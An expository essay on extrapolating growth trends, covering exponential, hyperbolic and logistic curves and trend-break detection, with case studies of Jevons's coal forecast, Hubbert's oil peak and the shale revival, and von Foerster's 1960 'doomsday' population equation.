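# Long-running trends that broke, and what they teach about extrapolating technological progress

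## Growth curves and what it means for a trend to break

A quantity that starts at 100 and gains 7 units a year grows eightfold in a century. If it instead gains 7% a year, it doubles about every ten years and grows about 868-fold in a century. World oil consumption grew 7% a year until the 1970s, when it stopped doubling every decade. The systems analyst Donella Meadows pointed out that, at that pace, the world burned as much oil in each decade as in all of history before it, and producers had to discover as much again as they had ever discovered.

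Extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by continuing the pattern of its past values. People have relied on it for coal output, population, aircraft speed, electricity demand and processor clock speed. Each grew so steadily for so long that many planners treated the growth as permanent, and then each trend broke. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, which is to fit a line or curve to the historical data and extend it forward. The paper notes that success depends on picking a suitable curve. This is hard because curves that fit the same past almost equally well can give very different forecasts.

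### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Growth is exponential when a quantity rises by a constant percentage per period. The physicist Albert Bartlett (1978), in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, wanted every American to know the arithmetic, which Bartlett wrote as

$$x(t) = x_0 e^{kt} = x_0 \, 2^{t/T_2}$$

where $x_0$ is the starting value, $k$ the fractional growth per year and $T_2$ the doubling time. The doubling time equals $(\ln 2)/k$, or about 70 divided by the percentage growth rate: 14 years at 5%, ten years at 7%. It stays the same however large the quantity has become.

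In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself rises. The simplest version is

$$x(t) = \frac{C}{t^* - t}$$

with $C$ a constant and $t^*$ a fixed date. The growth rate at any moment is $1/(t^* - t)$, so it is 1% a year a century before $t^*$ and 10% a year a decade before, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before it. At $t^*$ the formula gives infinity. Nothing real gets there, so a hyperbolic trend has to break before a date that anyone can read off the equation (the "doomsday equation" for world population is the famous case).

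A logistic curve, or sigmoid, has a ceiling. If $N$ is the quantity, $r$ its initial growth rate and $K$ the ceiling, then

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right), \qquad N(t) = \frac{K}{1 + \frac{K - N_0}{N_0}\, e^{-rt}}$$

where $N_0$ is the starting value. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) gives epidemics, smartphones and power-generation technologies as things that spread this way. While $N$ is tiny compared with $K$, the bracket in the left-hand equation is close to 1 and the growth is exponential for all practical purposes. The bracket then shrinks. At $N = K/2$ the curve passes its inflection point, where the yearly increase is at its largest, and from there it flattens as a mirror image of its rise. Not every S-shaped curve is so symmetrical. The Gompertz curve, another favourite of forecasters, passes its inflection point at about 37% of the ceiling, which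 leaves a longer slow stretch at the end.

The ceiling has little effect early on, as the numbers below show. All three curves start at 1 and at first double about every ten years.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 40 | 16 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| 60 | 64 | 63.6 | 60.2 |
| 80 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 100 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
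| 120 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |
| 140 | 16,384 | 6,210 | 943 |

The curve with the ceiling of 1,000 reaches its inflection point just before year 100. At year 60, it is only 6% below the exponential, and its growth rate has fallen from 6.9% to 6.5% a year. Measurement error of a few percent would hide that difference. The two logistic curves are just as hard to tell apart at year 60, although one ceiling is ten times the other and their values differ more than sixfold by year 140. This is why forecasters struggle to fit logistic curves to noisy data.

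Most charts of long-run growth use a logarithmic scale, on which equal vertical distances stand for equal ratios: the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Hyperbolic growth bends upward and logistic growth bends over towards the horizontal. (There is a trick for straightening a logistic curve too. As *Electricity in international comparison* explains, the ratio of $N$ to what remains, $K - N$, grows exponentially all the way. One has to know $K$ first, of course.)

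A logarithmic scale is convenient, but it also makes bold forecasts look cautious. Fallacy Files' *Over-Extrapolation* reproduces a chart from 23 March 2020 that uses this scale and extends the count of confirmed American Covid-19 cases with a straight dashed line. The line was an exponential forecast, and it reached one million cases around 2 or 3 April. It was about right for several days, but more than two weeks after the forecast date for one million cases, the official count was 746,625.

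### Telling a break from scatter

No real series sits exactly on its trend line. A trend break is a lasting change in the growth rate that is larger than the past scatter around the line would explain.

The recent debate over whether global warming has sped up is a good example because statisticians have studied it closely. The slopes are in degrees per year, but the same reasoning applies to the slope of a line on a logarithmic scale. *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) examined four temperature records up to 2023. In one of them, the strongest candidate for a break after 1970 was 2012, when the trend rose from 0.019 °C a year to 0.029 °C a year. That 53% increase looks like a kink on a chart, but the later slope would have had to be at least 0.039 °C a year, more than double the earlier one, for the test to distinguish it from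 no change.

A change in the warming trend is hard to establish partly because warm years tend to follow warm years, so a run of them can look like a new trend. When Beaulieu and colleagues deliberately ignored this dependence, they found several spurious changes after 1970. It is also hard because nobody specified the break date in advance. Someone who checks every year in the record for the sharpest bend will always find a fairly sharp one, so a sound test has to require stronger evidence to account for the search. Breaks near the end of a series are the hardest to confirm. A change beginning in 2010 would have to steepen the trend by 84% to be detectable with data to 2024, but by only 39% with data to 2040.

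In 2026 the climate researchers Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf tried again after subtracting the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun. Tandon (2026), in *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study*, reports that the acceleration then passed 98% confidence in all five records they used, while the same tests on the unadjusted data did not reach 95%. Removing known noise can thus reveal a break sooner, but the result then depends on the adjustment being sound. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather told Tandon that removing El Niño effects is "more of an art than a science", and Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, objects that the tests do not account for the uncertainty in that step. Beaulieu welcomed the result but warned that the acceleration may prove temporary, in which case it would not be "lasting", as the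 definition requires.

Economists have the same difficulty with productivity. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen 2001) reviews the tests they developed for breaks of unknown date and applies them to American manufacturing. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* shows that the evidence for a slowdown in Canada after 1990 shifted considerably from year to year as statisticians revised the data and new observations arrived. Breaks can be detected sooner in a very smooth series, but a planner who waits for statistical proof of a break in a noisy one will get it years after the decisions that depended on it.

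Growth can continue after a trend breaks. Bartlett's example in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* is a fall in world population growth from 1.9% to 1.64% a year. At the lower rate, the next billion people would arrive in 13.6 years instead of 11.7, but Bartlett wrote that the report that gave the growth rates seemed to suggest the population crisis had passed.

### Four ways a trend can end

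The economist Herbert Stein told a congressional committee in 1986 that "if something cannot go on forever it will stop", a remark now known as Stein's Law. It is true, but we can't tell from it when or why a trend will stop. The causes fall into four groups, each of which leaves different kinds of evidence before the trend breaks.

A resource may run short or become expensive. Bartlett imagined a bottle holding one bacterium at 11:00, with the population doubling every minute until it fills the bottle at noon. The bottle is only about 3% full at 11:55 and half full at 11:59, and a second bottle of the same size would last one more minute. Real resources rarely run out that abruptly, and Bartlett cautioned that mineral production will not grow exponentially until the last day and then drop to zero. Miners usually take the cheap deposits first, so costs can rise and buyers can look for substitutes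 long before anything is exhausted. Price is therefore as important to watch as the quantity left in the ground.

A trend may break because it reaches a physical limit. An electric motor that already turns 95% of its input into motion cannot double its efficiency. Physical limits are the easiest to calculate in advance, but they often apply to one technology rather than to the quantity being charted. Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the airspeed record as a succession of propellers, turbojets and later engines, each of which improved until it neared its own limit and a better one replaced it. In such cases, the trend can continue beyond any single technology if a successor arrives in time.

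A trend may break because a driver, something that must keep increasing for the trend to continue, stops growing. Investment and research staff are examples, and either can stop growing while the technology is still far from its physical limits. Suppose a trend needs a budget that grows 20% a year, in an economy that grows 3% a year, and the budget starts at a thousandth of the economy. After about 45 years, the budget would equal the whole economy. The budget's growth has to slow well before then, and the trend will slow with it unless each dollar starts to buy more progress.

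Finally, a trend can end because people no longer want more or won't permit it. A household with two refrigerators seldom needs a third, and a government can ban a machine that works well. Such endings are probably the hardest to foresee from engineering data, because the machine itself hasn't changed. These causes can also combine with the others. Astral Codex Ten, for example, attributes the end of the airspeed trend to ramjets topping out at about 3,500 km/h and to a lack of economic or regulatory will to develop anything faster.

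### Outside and inside views

A forecaster can judge whether a trend will last by studying its mechanism, which psychologists call the inside view, or by looking at how similar cases turned out, which they call the outside view. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells the standard illustration, from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. A team writing a new school curriculum in Israel estimated that it would need 18 to 30 months. When someone then asked the team's expert how comparable teams had fared, he recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

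Flyvbjerg turns the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a class of past cases, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, finds how their outcomes were distributed, and places the new case within that distribution. He developed it for transport projects, where railway costs had missed their forecasts by 44.7% on average and forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years. None of the several hundred forecasts he and his co-workers had reviewed used a reference class.

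An outside view of a trend asks how often similar trends have continued for another ten or twenty years. Extrapolating a single trend line is not quite the same, though it also ignores the mechanism. In Flyvbjerg's account, the curriculum team went wrong partly by extrapolating its own progress. The outside view depends on which trends count as similar, and Flyvbjerg concedes that a good reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. He also concedes that precedent may fail to predict outcomes more extreme than any before.

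The inside view is strongest where people understand the process. As Astral Codex Ten observes, epidemiologists can estimate the ceiling of the curve before it bends if they know how fast a disease spreads, how quickly patients recover and how many people are susceptible. In the dispute over warming, Lenssen similarly holds that trustworthy predictions of the future rate depend on knowing what is driving the change, which a test for a break does not identify. But a forecast based on a half-understood mechanism can be as misleading as one that simply extends the trend line.

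When almost nothing else is known about a trend, the Astral Codex Ten post estimates its remaining life from its age. If an observer comes upon a process at a random point in its life, the median guess for its remaining life equals its age so far. In the post's version, a trend of age $T$ has a $t/(T+t)$ chance of ending within the next $t$ years. The post takes the current era of AI scaling to be seven years old, which gives it a 22% chance of ending within two years. A fifty-year-old trend has a one in six chance of ending within a decade. The assumption of a random point is weak, because people tend to ask about a trend when it has become remarkable or has begun to look strained, and they have a good deal of freedom in choosing when it started.

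A collection of broken trends cannot show how often trends break, because its cases were chosen by their outcome. Ten broken trends might come out of twelve or out of a thousand. Kahneman's expert could identify a 40% risk of never finishing because he counted the teams that gave up as well as those that finished. Astral Codex Ten's "hall of fame" of forecasters who predicted a flattening too early is biased in the opposite direction, since Alexander picked cases in which the flattening did not come when predicted. Estimating how often trends break requires listing the trends before looking at how they ended.

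## British coal and American oil

In the 1860s Britain used more coal than all other countries put together. Coal smelted the country's iron and powered the steam engines in its factories and ships, and consumption rose almost every year. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons asked how long that growth could last.

### A thousand years of coal, or a hundred

The geologist Edward Hull estimated that Britain had 83,000 million tons of coal within 4,000 feet of the surface, enough to last 993 years at the 1861 rate of 83.6 million tons a year. Many people found such figures comforting. When a Mr Vivian asserted that South Wales alone could supply all England for 500 years, the economist Jevons replied that this was true only at the present rate of consumption, "which is quite beside the question" (quoted in Resilience's *Jevons’ coal question*, 2011).

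Jevons had only ten years of reliable figures for estimating the growth rate, because the official returns began in 1854. Output had grown 3.26% a year from 1854 to 1863. He thought that trade cycles distorted this number, so he compared two boom years, 1854 and 1861, which gave 3.7%, and settled on 3.5%. As a check, he projected the rate back to 1801 and got 10.2 million tons, close to Hull's guess of 10 million. Other published estimates for the first half of the century were between a quarter and almost a half lower than his. He distrusted them, and had some reason to, since several estimates from around 1850 had turned out to be little more than half the true amount. Still, most of the trend he projected was his own reconstruction.

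Projected forward, output $n$ years after 1861 is $83.6 \times 1.035^n$ million tons. Since $1.035^{100}$ is about 31.2, output in 1961 would be some 2,600 million tons, and the table in his twelfth chapter does give 2,607.5 million. Adding up all the years from 1861 to 1970 gives

$$83.6 \times \frac{1.035^{110} - 1}{0.035} \approx 102{,}700 \text{ million tons}$$

which is more than Hull's entire estimate. In general, if a stock $R$ supplies a yearly use that starts at $P_0$ and grows at rate $g$, it lasts

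$$T = \frac{\ln(1 + gR/P_0)}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years. The table applies this formula to Hull's estimate and to two larger stocks.

| Coal in the ground (million tons) | No growth | 2% a year | 3.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83,000 (Hull) | 993 years | 153 years | 104 years |
| 124,500 (half as much again) | 1,489 years | 173 years | 115 years |
| 830,000 (ten times as much) | 9,928 years | 267 years | 170 years |

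If coal consumption grows at 3.5% a year, having 50% more coal extends the supply by only eleven years. Jevons understood this and attached little importance to an exact estimate of the reserves, though he thought the extra coal might delay the climax of growth by a generation, which is longer than the calculation implies. The growth rate matters far more, since cutting it from 3.5% to 2% adds 49 years with no additional coal.

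Jevons worried that coal would become too expensive, not that the mines would run empty. In the preface to his second edition he called them "literally inexhaustible", because miners could always go deeper at a higher cost. The deepest British mine went down about 2,500 feet, and he reckoned that manufacturers would pay double for their fuel if all coal came from an average depth of 2,000 feet. Deep shafts also tied up capital for years before anyone knew whether they would be profitable. The pit at Monkwearmouth took twenty years to complete, and the one at Dukinfield took almost ten to reach coal at 2,150 feet. He expected industry to move to countries with cheaper coal long before Britain mined its last seam.

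### How readers mistook the projection for a prophecy

People began misreading Jevons's table almost at once. A newspaper correspondent claimed that the book implied a British population of 576 million in 1961, and Jevons protested that he had written nothing of the kind. Royal Commissions appointed in 1866 and 1901 studied the coal supply, and both treated the table as his forecast. Because actual output was well below its figures, they considered his argument discredited.

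The economist A. W. Flux objected to this in his preface to the third edition of *The Coal Question* (1906). Jevons had written, just after the table, that he was "far from asserting" that miners would work the coalfields to 4,000 feet in little more than a century. He argued that continued growth would require more coal than Britain could ever produce, so growth had to slow, and he thought the check must become perceptible within a century. Flux pointed out that growth had visibly slowed within twenty years, which was consistent with Jevons's argument.

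Flux also accused Jevons's critics of the mistake they blamed on him, extending a recent rate of change into the distant future. In R. Price-Williams's tables for the first commission, for example, the yearly increase in output kept shrinking at its recent pace. But Price-Williams also gave a reason for the slowdown. In 1889 he argued, in a passage quoted in Resilience, that the arrival of steam power had caused a rapid and abnormal burst of growth, which could not continue. Flux similarly accepted that coal use rises faster while a country is installing its steam engines than it needs to once they are in place. On this account, coal output would follow an S-shaped curve even if no mine ever became more expensive to work.

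By 1906 growth in British coal output had settled at about 2% a year. Flux plotted output on a logarithmic scale and found the line nearly straight, with only indecisive signs of further slowing. He calculated that even 2% growth would bring annual output to some 1,500 million tons by the end of the twentieth century, so he repeated the conclusion that growth must slow within a hundred years. He thought the data gave no reliable basis for dating the end of growth, which came in 1913.

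### The peak of 1913

British coal output peaked in 1913 at 292 million tonnes, according to Our World in Data. Other accounts give 287 million because they use long tons of 1,016 kilograms, as Jevons did. His projection of 3.5% annual growth reaches 500 million long tons in 1913, so actual output was 57% of the projected figure. Jevons was much more accurate in a remark that critics seldom quote. He wrote that if the check came within half a century, consumption by then would probably be three or four times what it was. In 1913, fifty years after the last figures in his table of returns, output was 3.3 times as large.

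The industry had grown by hiring more miners. According to Resilience, the number of people working in coal mines rose from 315,000 in 1865 to 1.13 million in 1913, about 2.5% of the population. Over the same period, the coal mined per hour of labour fell from around 0.14 tons to 0.11. The workforce therefore had to grow faster than output, and the owners could not afford wages that would attract enough miners while also matching foreign prices.

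Vivian and Hull had raised this possibility in the 1860s, when they doubted that the mining population could keep growing. Jevons dismissed their doubt because the census showed 246,613 coal miners in 1861, a third more than in 1851. He did not extend that trend as he had the one for coal. At 3% a year, the workforce would have reached 4.7 million by 1961.

It is less clear how far geology caused the trouble. Miners were working deeper and thinner seams, as Jevons had foreseen, which lowered their output per hour. But British owners were also slow to mechanise. Machines cut only 8.5% of their coal in 1913, and British engineers still mistrusted electricity when it was already common in German and Belgian mines. German miners overtook the British in output per hour after 1910 and produced 23.6% more by 1935, although Flux had noted that much of Germany's coal lay at great depth.

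The First World War then took many miners into the army, and the industry's troubles continued after the war. Resilience describes how Germany's deliveries of free coal to France and Italy as reparations took export markets from Britain, and how the navy switched from coal to oil. By the last quarter of 1925 owners were selling 73% of British coal at a loss. Strikes cut output by 30% in 1921 and 50% in 1926. Plenty of coal remained underground, but it cost too much to bring up. According to the UK government's *DUKES 2026 Chapter 2* (2026), Britain produced 120,000 tonnes in 2025, less than half its average daily output in 1913.

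### Substitutes and the Jevons paradox

Jevons was most wrong about the consequences. He expected the end of cheap coal to leave Britain with more people than it could employ. The country would then sink into poverty or lose its young people every year to emigration. Britain lost its industrial lead but stayed prosperous.

Jevons had considered the obvious solutions, including petroleum and imported coal, and rejected them. In a passage that Resilience quotes, he conceded that petroleum was better than coal for many purposes, but called it "the Essence of Coal" and thought its natural supply far more limited. It cost £15 a ton, and the only way he knew to make more was to distil it from coal. This was reasonable in 1865, when the oil industry was six years old. He rejected coal imports even more firmly. Coal was so bulky, he argued, that industries would move to the foreign coalfield before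 anyone shipped the coal to Britain, and he called a return trade "a commercial impossibility and absurdity". Since 2001, Britain has imported more coal than it has mined, according to Our World in Data. By then, the industries he had expected to move had mostly stopped running on coal.

Jevons's argument about fuel efficiency has lasted better. He argued that more efficient engines would increase demand for coal by making it more profitable to use, whereas many people hoped they would make the supply last longer. Economists now call this effect the Jevons paradox. Suppose a new engine gets twice as much work from a ton of coal. The fuel cost of each unit of work halves, so factories install more engines and find new uses for them. If they end up wanting more than twice as much work, total coal use rises. If they want only 50% more, it falls by a quarter.

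The outcome therefore depends on the unmet demand for cheap power, which was large in 1865 but much smaller between the wars. The economist H. W. Singer, quoted in Resilience, estimated that efficiency gains from 1924 to 1935 left industrial coal use 28% below what it would have been without them. The economy grew in those years without using more coal, which Jevons had thought impossible.

Jevons projected a trend that began around 1781, the earliest date to which he thought he could safely extend his growth rate. He published his argument in 1865. Growth in British coal output slowed from about 3.5% to 2% a year by the 1880s and stopped in 1913. The trend broke because the industry could no longer find enough miners at a wage it could pay.

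### Hubbert's curve

Jevons argued that growth had to slow but did not say when. Ninety years later M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, tried to work out the date for American oil. He presented his answer to the industry at a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute in March 1956.

Hubbert's *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956) began with the same arithmetic of doubling. American crude oil output grew 7.9% a year from 1880 to 1930, doubling every 8.7 years, and then fell below that trend. Producers took 80 years, from 1859 to 1939, to extract the first half of all the American oil extracted by the end of 1955, and only 16 years to extract the second half.

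Hubbert then noted that production of any finite resource starts at zero and must eventually return to zero. On a chart of yearly production, the area under the curve is the total amount ever produced, so anyone with an estimate of that total can sketch future production by drawing a curve that encloses the right area. Hubbert did this on a grid in which each rectangle stood for 25 billion barrels.

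Hubbert based his estimate of the total on another geologist's figure of 110 billion barrels on land. He raised it to 130 billion because recovery methods had improved, then added 20 billion for offshore oil. The resulting 150 billion barrels equaled six rectangles on his graph, of which the country had already used a little more than two. The peak had to lie ahead because output was still rising, but he also had to leave room under the curve for the slow decline of old fields. He found it almost impossible to draw a curve that did not peak at about 1965. In case 150 billion was too low, he also tried 200 billion, which meant adding the equivalent of eight fields the size of East Texas, and the peak moved to about 1970.

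Hubbert drew these curves by eye, without a formula for their shape. The logistic equation gives nearly the same dates and makes it easier to see why they are so close together. If $Q$ is the oil produced so far and the ceiling $U$ is the total that producers will ever extract, yearly production $P$ is

$$P = \frac{dQ}{dt} = rQ\left(1 - \frac{Q}{U}\right)$$

Early on, production grows with the industry's accumulated experience and discoveries, which $Q$ represents. Later the shrinking share of oil still to come, $1 - Q/U$, holds it back. The derivative $dP/dQ = r(1 - 2Q/U)$ is zero at $Q = U/2$, the curve's inflection point, so production peaks when half of the oil is gone. If producers have extracted $Q_0$ by the date $t_0$, the logistic curve reaches that halfway point at

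$$t_{\text{peak}} = t_0 + \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{U - Q_0}{Q_0}$$

By the start of 1956 the United States had produced 52.5 billion barrels, including 2.42 billion in 1955. With $U = 150$, the production equation gives $r = 7.1\%$ a year, and the peak comes 8.7 years later, in the second half of 1964. With $U = 200$ and the same $r$, it comes after 14.6 years, in the middle of 1970. A third more oil delays the peak by less than six years. (If $r$ is refitted so that the larger total also matches production in 1955, the delay is nearly eight.)

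Half of the extra 50 billion barrels comes out after the peak. That leaves 25 billion to produce beforehand, when the country is already extracting about 3 billion a year and the rate is still rising. Jevons had found the same logarithmic relationship between the size of a resource and how long it lasts in his coal calculations. It makes the forecast peak date fairly insensitive to errors in the resource estimate, provided that growth continues as expected and the peak is already near.

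### 1970 and the shale revival

American oil production did peak in 1970. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Annual Petroleum Production in the United States More Than Doubled* (2019) puts it at 11.3 million barrels a day that year, including the liquids that producers separate from natural gas. The successful forecast made Hubbert famous, but his own estimate had put the peak five years too early. The correct date came from the larger total, which he had included in case his estimate was too low.

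Hubbert was also right about technology in the short run. In 1956, producers recovered only about a third of the oil in a field. He expected that share to rise, but too slowly to affect the peak significantly in the next 10 or 15 years. He thought better recovery would make the later decline gentler, and the decline was gentler than the logistic curve implies. With a total of 200 billion barrels, that curve falls to about a quarter of its peak by 2008. Actual output in 2008 was 6.8 million barrels a day, or 60% of the 1970 level, although this figure includes Alaska and natural gas liquids, which he had left out.

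The decline in output reversed in 2008, according to the EIA, the American government's energy statistics agency. Drillers had learned to drill sideways through a layer of shale and crack the rock with water and sand under high pressure, releasing oil too tightly trapped for an ordinary well. (The "oil shale" that Hubbert counted separately, at 1,000 billion barrels, is a different rock that yields oil when heated.) Combined production of crude oil and natural gas liquids passed its 1970 record in 2014.

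Richter (2026), in *The US, Largest Crude Oil Producer in the World*, puts crude output for 2025 at 13.59 million barrels a day, up 172% since 2008, which implies about 5 million in 2008. The logistic curve with 200 billion barrels falls below 0.8 million by 2025. Alaska and deep water do not account for the difference. EIA's *U.S. crude oil production rose in 2025, setting new record* (2026) attributes 11.3 million barrels a day to the mainland states, excluding the Gulf. That is as much crude as the whole country's 1970 output of crude and natural gas liquids combined. Output has since risen to a record 14.088 million barrels a day in the week ending 27 November 2026, according to Report.az's *US oil production hits record 14.088 million barrels per day* (2026), and the official forecast for 2027 is an average of 14.3 million.

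AAPG Explorer, the magazine of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists, defends Hubbert by arguing that his forecast assumed the technology and discovery rate of the time. MarineLink, a shipping news site, considers the forecast disproved. Hubbert's paper does state its assumptions, and it limits reserves to oil that producers could extract "by methods now in use". But he also drew the curve down to zero, over many decades in which those methods were bound to change.

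Hubbert's own evidence included a state where oil production had peaked twice. In Illinois, glacial deposits cover most of the bedrock, and prospectors who relied on what they could see at the surface had found nearly all they could within about five years of 1905. Output declined for the next 25 years. Then in 1937 companies began exploring with the seismograph, which uses sound waves to map buried rock, and by 1940 production had reached a second peak considerably higher than the first. Hubbert expected a third cycle in Illinois, from deeper rocks that nobody had yet explored. His theory allowed a production curve to have several peaks, but he drew the national curve with only one. US production after 2008 looks a good deal like Illinois production after 1937.

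### The world forecast

Hubbert assumed that the world would produce a total of 1,250 billion barrels of oil, with a peak in about 2000. Output in 2025 averaged 79 million barrels a day, or about 29 billion a year, according to Trend's *Global oil production to rise to 80.87M barrels in 2027* (2026). At that rate, the world would produce Hubbert's entire total in about 43 years. EIA expects output to fall to 76.1 million barrels a day in 2026 because of the conflict in the Middle East, then rise to 80.9 million in 2027.

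The American peak was much easier to forecast than the world peak. By 1956 the United States had used 35% of Hubbert's estimate of its oil, and its peak was nine to fifteen years off. The world had used only about 7% of its oil and gas. If it had used the same share of its oil alone, and oil consumption kept growing 7% a year, the logistic formula puts the peak 38 years away. That left far more time for the estimate of total oil or the growth rate to prove wrong, and both did. Oil consumption stopped growing 7% a year in the 1970s, which made the supply last longer, as slower growth had done for British coal.

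The world total was also much less certain. The geologist L. G. Weeks had estimated the Middle East's oil at 155 billion barrels. A few years later companies had proved more than that, and Hubbert raised the figure to 375 billion, which he called a rough order of magnitude. The estimate had more than doubled within a decade, so it would probably change again.

### Why resource forecasts fail

Hull's 83,000 million tons and Hubbert's 150 billion barrels are estimates of what people could extract with certain methods at a cost buyers would accept, not measurements of what is in the ground. Methods, costs and what buyers will accept can all change. EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) reports that oil companies in the two main parts of the Permian Basin, the shale region of Texas and New Mexico that supplies nearly half of American crude, need $63 to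 $69 a barrel to cover their costs. Oil averaged $65 in 2025 and $84 in the first eight months of 2026, and the higher prices brought more drilling. At $40 a barrel, much of the same rock would not count as a resource.

A new extraction method adds to the supply, so it can restart a trend that had ended for good reasons. Substitution reduces demand and can make the remaining supply irrelevant, as happened to most of Britain's coal. Both are hard to predict, even when someone is looking for them. Hubbert, unlike Jevons, was confident that there would be a substitute, and he devoted the second half of his paper to nuclear power. He calculated that one square mile of a uranium-bearing shale in Tennessee held as much energy as 30 billion barrels of oil. He assumed that breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they consume, would become standard fairly soon, but they never did, and shale became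 important as a source of oil instead.

The exponential growth of American oil output began around 1880 and had already slowed by 1930. Hubbert made his forecast in 1956, and output stopped growing in 1970. Growth had depended on finding new fields that ordinary wells could drain. When those discoveries could no longer sustain it, another way of drilling took 38 years to replace them.

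## World population growth since 1960

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) found that the curve that best fitted the history of world population reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist who worked on cybernetics at the University of Illinois, wrote the paper with two of his students. They argued that because technology had always kept pace with population growth, our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would "be squeezed to death".

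### Coalitions against nature

The argument starts from the ordinary equation for a population of size $N$,

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \alpha N$$

where $\alpha$ is yearly births per head minus yearly deaths per head. For fruit flies in a milk bottle, $\alpha$ falls as $N$ rises, because the flies compete for food. If it falls in a straight line, the result is a logistic curve.

Von Foerster and colleagues thought that people might be different because they can communicate. Animals that cannot do so play a competitive game against one another. People form coalitions, and in the limit the whole species acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition is better at removing hazards and improving living conditions, so $\alpha$ should rise with $N$. The authors tried $\alpha = \alpha_0 N^{1/k}$, leaving the data to determine the constants $\alpha_0$ and $k$. The equation becomes

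$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \alpha_0 N^{1 + 1/k}$$

Dividing by $N^{1+1/k}$ and integrating from the present to the date $t_0$ at which $N$ becomes infinite gives $kN^{-1/k} = \alpha_0 (t_0 - t)$, or

$$N = \frac{K}{(t_0 - t)^k}, \qquad K = \left(\frac{k}{\alpha_0}\right)^k$$

With $k = 1$ this is the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth. The growth rate is $k$ divided by the years remaining.

The authors collected 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and fitted the formula by least squares. They got $t_0 = 2026.87 \pm 5.5$ years, $K = 1.79 \times 10^{11}$ and $k = 0.990 \pm 0.009$. The estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve. Yakovenko points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) that the exact day, 13 November, was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday.

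The authors claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They themselves had to extend the record by only 4%, so they expected to be within about ten years. But that 4% is a share of the calendar. Counted in doublings, the extrapolation was very long. On their formula, population doubled not quite five times between the birth of Christ and 1958, and it would double more than three times again by 2020. (They also ran the formula backwards for fun and found that a lone "Adam" would have lived 200 billion years ago.)

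### How the total hid the break

The formula predicted world population well for more than thirty years. The table compares its predictions with United Nations estimates of the actual population, rounded to the nearest 0.1 billion.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1993 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 2.9% |
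| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 14% |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 | 26% |

The equation predicted world population better than most demographers did throughout the 1970s and 1980s and began to fail around 1993, according to the historian Alan MacEachern in an article that SciTechDaily adapted as *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by the mathematician Brad Willms, still puts the population ahead of schedule at the halfway point in 1994. Stuart Umpleby of George Washington University had reached the same conclusion in his 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which he lists in *Papers on World Population*.

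That title was accurate, but the trend had broken twenty years earlier. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist quoted in UA.News's *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster*, dates the fastest population growth in history to the early 1960s. For the formula to hold, growth had to keep accelerating after that. Instead, the actual totals in the table imply growth of about 2% a year from 1960 to 1975, 1.7% from 1975 to 1993 and 1.4% from 1993 to 2000.

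The total kept up with the formula for so long because growth in the 1960s was faster than the formula required. The formula's growth rate is 1.5% in 1960 and does not reach 2% until 1977. By 1975 the real population was more than a tenth ahead, and slower growth took almost another twenty years to erase that lead. In 1993 the total was within a few percent of the formula, but growth was about half the rate the formula required.

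A slowdown shows up later in a total than in its growth rate, even when the total starts on trend. If growth runs half a percentage point below trend, the total falls behind by about half a percent each year. Past data here scattered around the trend by 7%, so the gap would take fourteen years to exceed that scatter. Anyone watching the growth rate could have seen the slowdown much sooner. In 1978 Bartlett discussed a fall to 1.64% a year, which came when the formula required 2%.

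The Slovene article *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026* reports Cohen's view that von Foerster's picture was right just as it stopped being right, and that nobody could have known this at the time. This seems fair, because a growth rate has to fall for several years before anyone can call its highest value a peak.

### The demographers reply

Demographers and mathematicians wrote to *Science* to call the paper "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". One of their objections, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), was that a population cannot double in less than the nine months it takes to make a baby. This rules out an infinite population but barely affects the forecast, because the formula's doubling time stays above nine months until 2025. A stricter limit changes little. If women of childbearing age are a quarter of the population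 and each has a baby every year, the birth rate is 25%, and the formula doesn't require growth that fast until late 2022, so biology alone gave no reason to doubt the figure for 2000.

Harold Dorn, another critic quoted in The Week, wrote in 1962 that events would discredit the forecast in record time. His prediction was nearly right for the growth rate but three decades off for total population.

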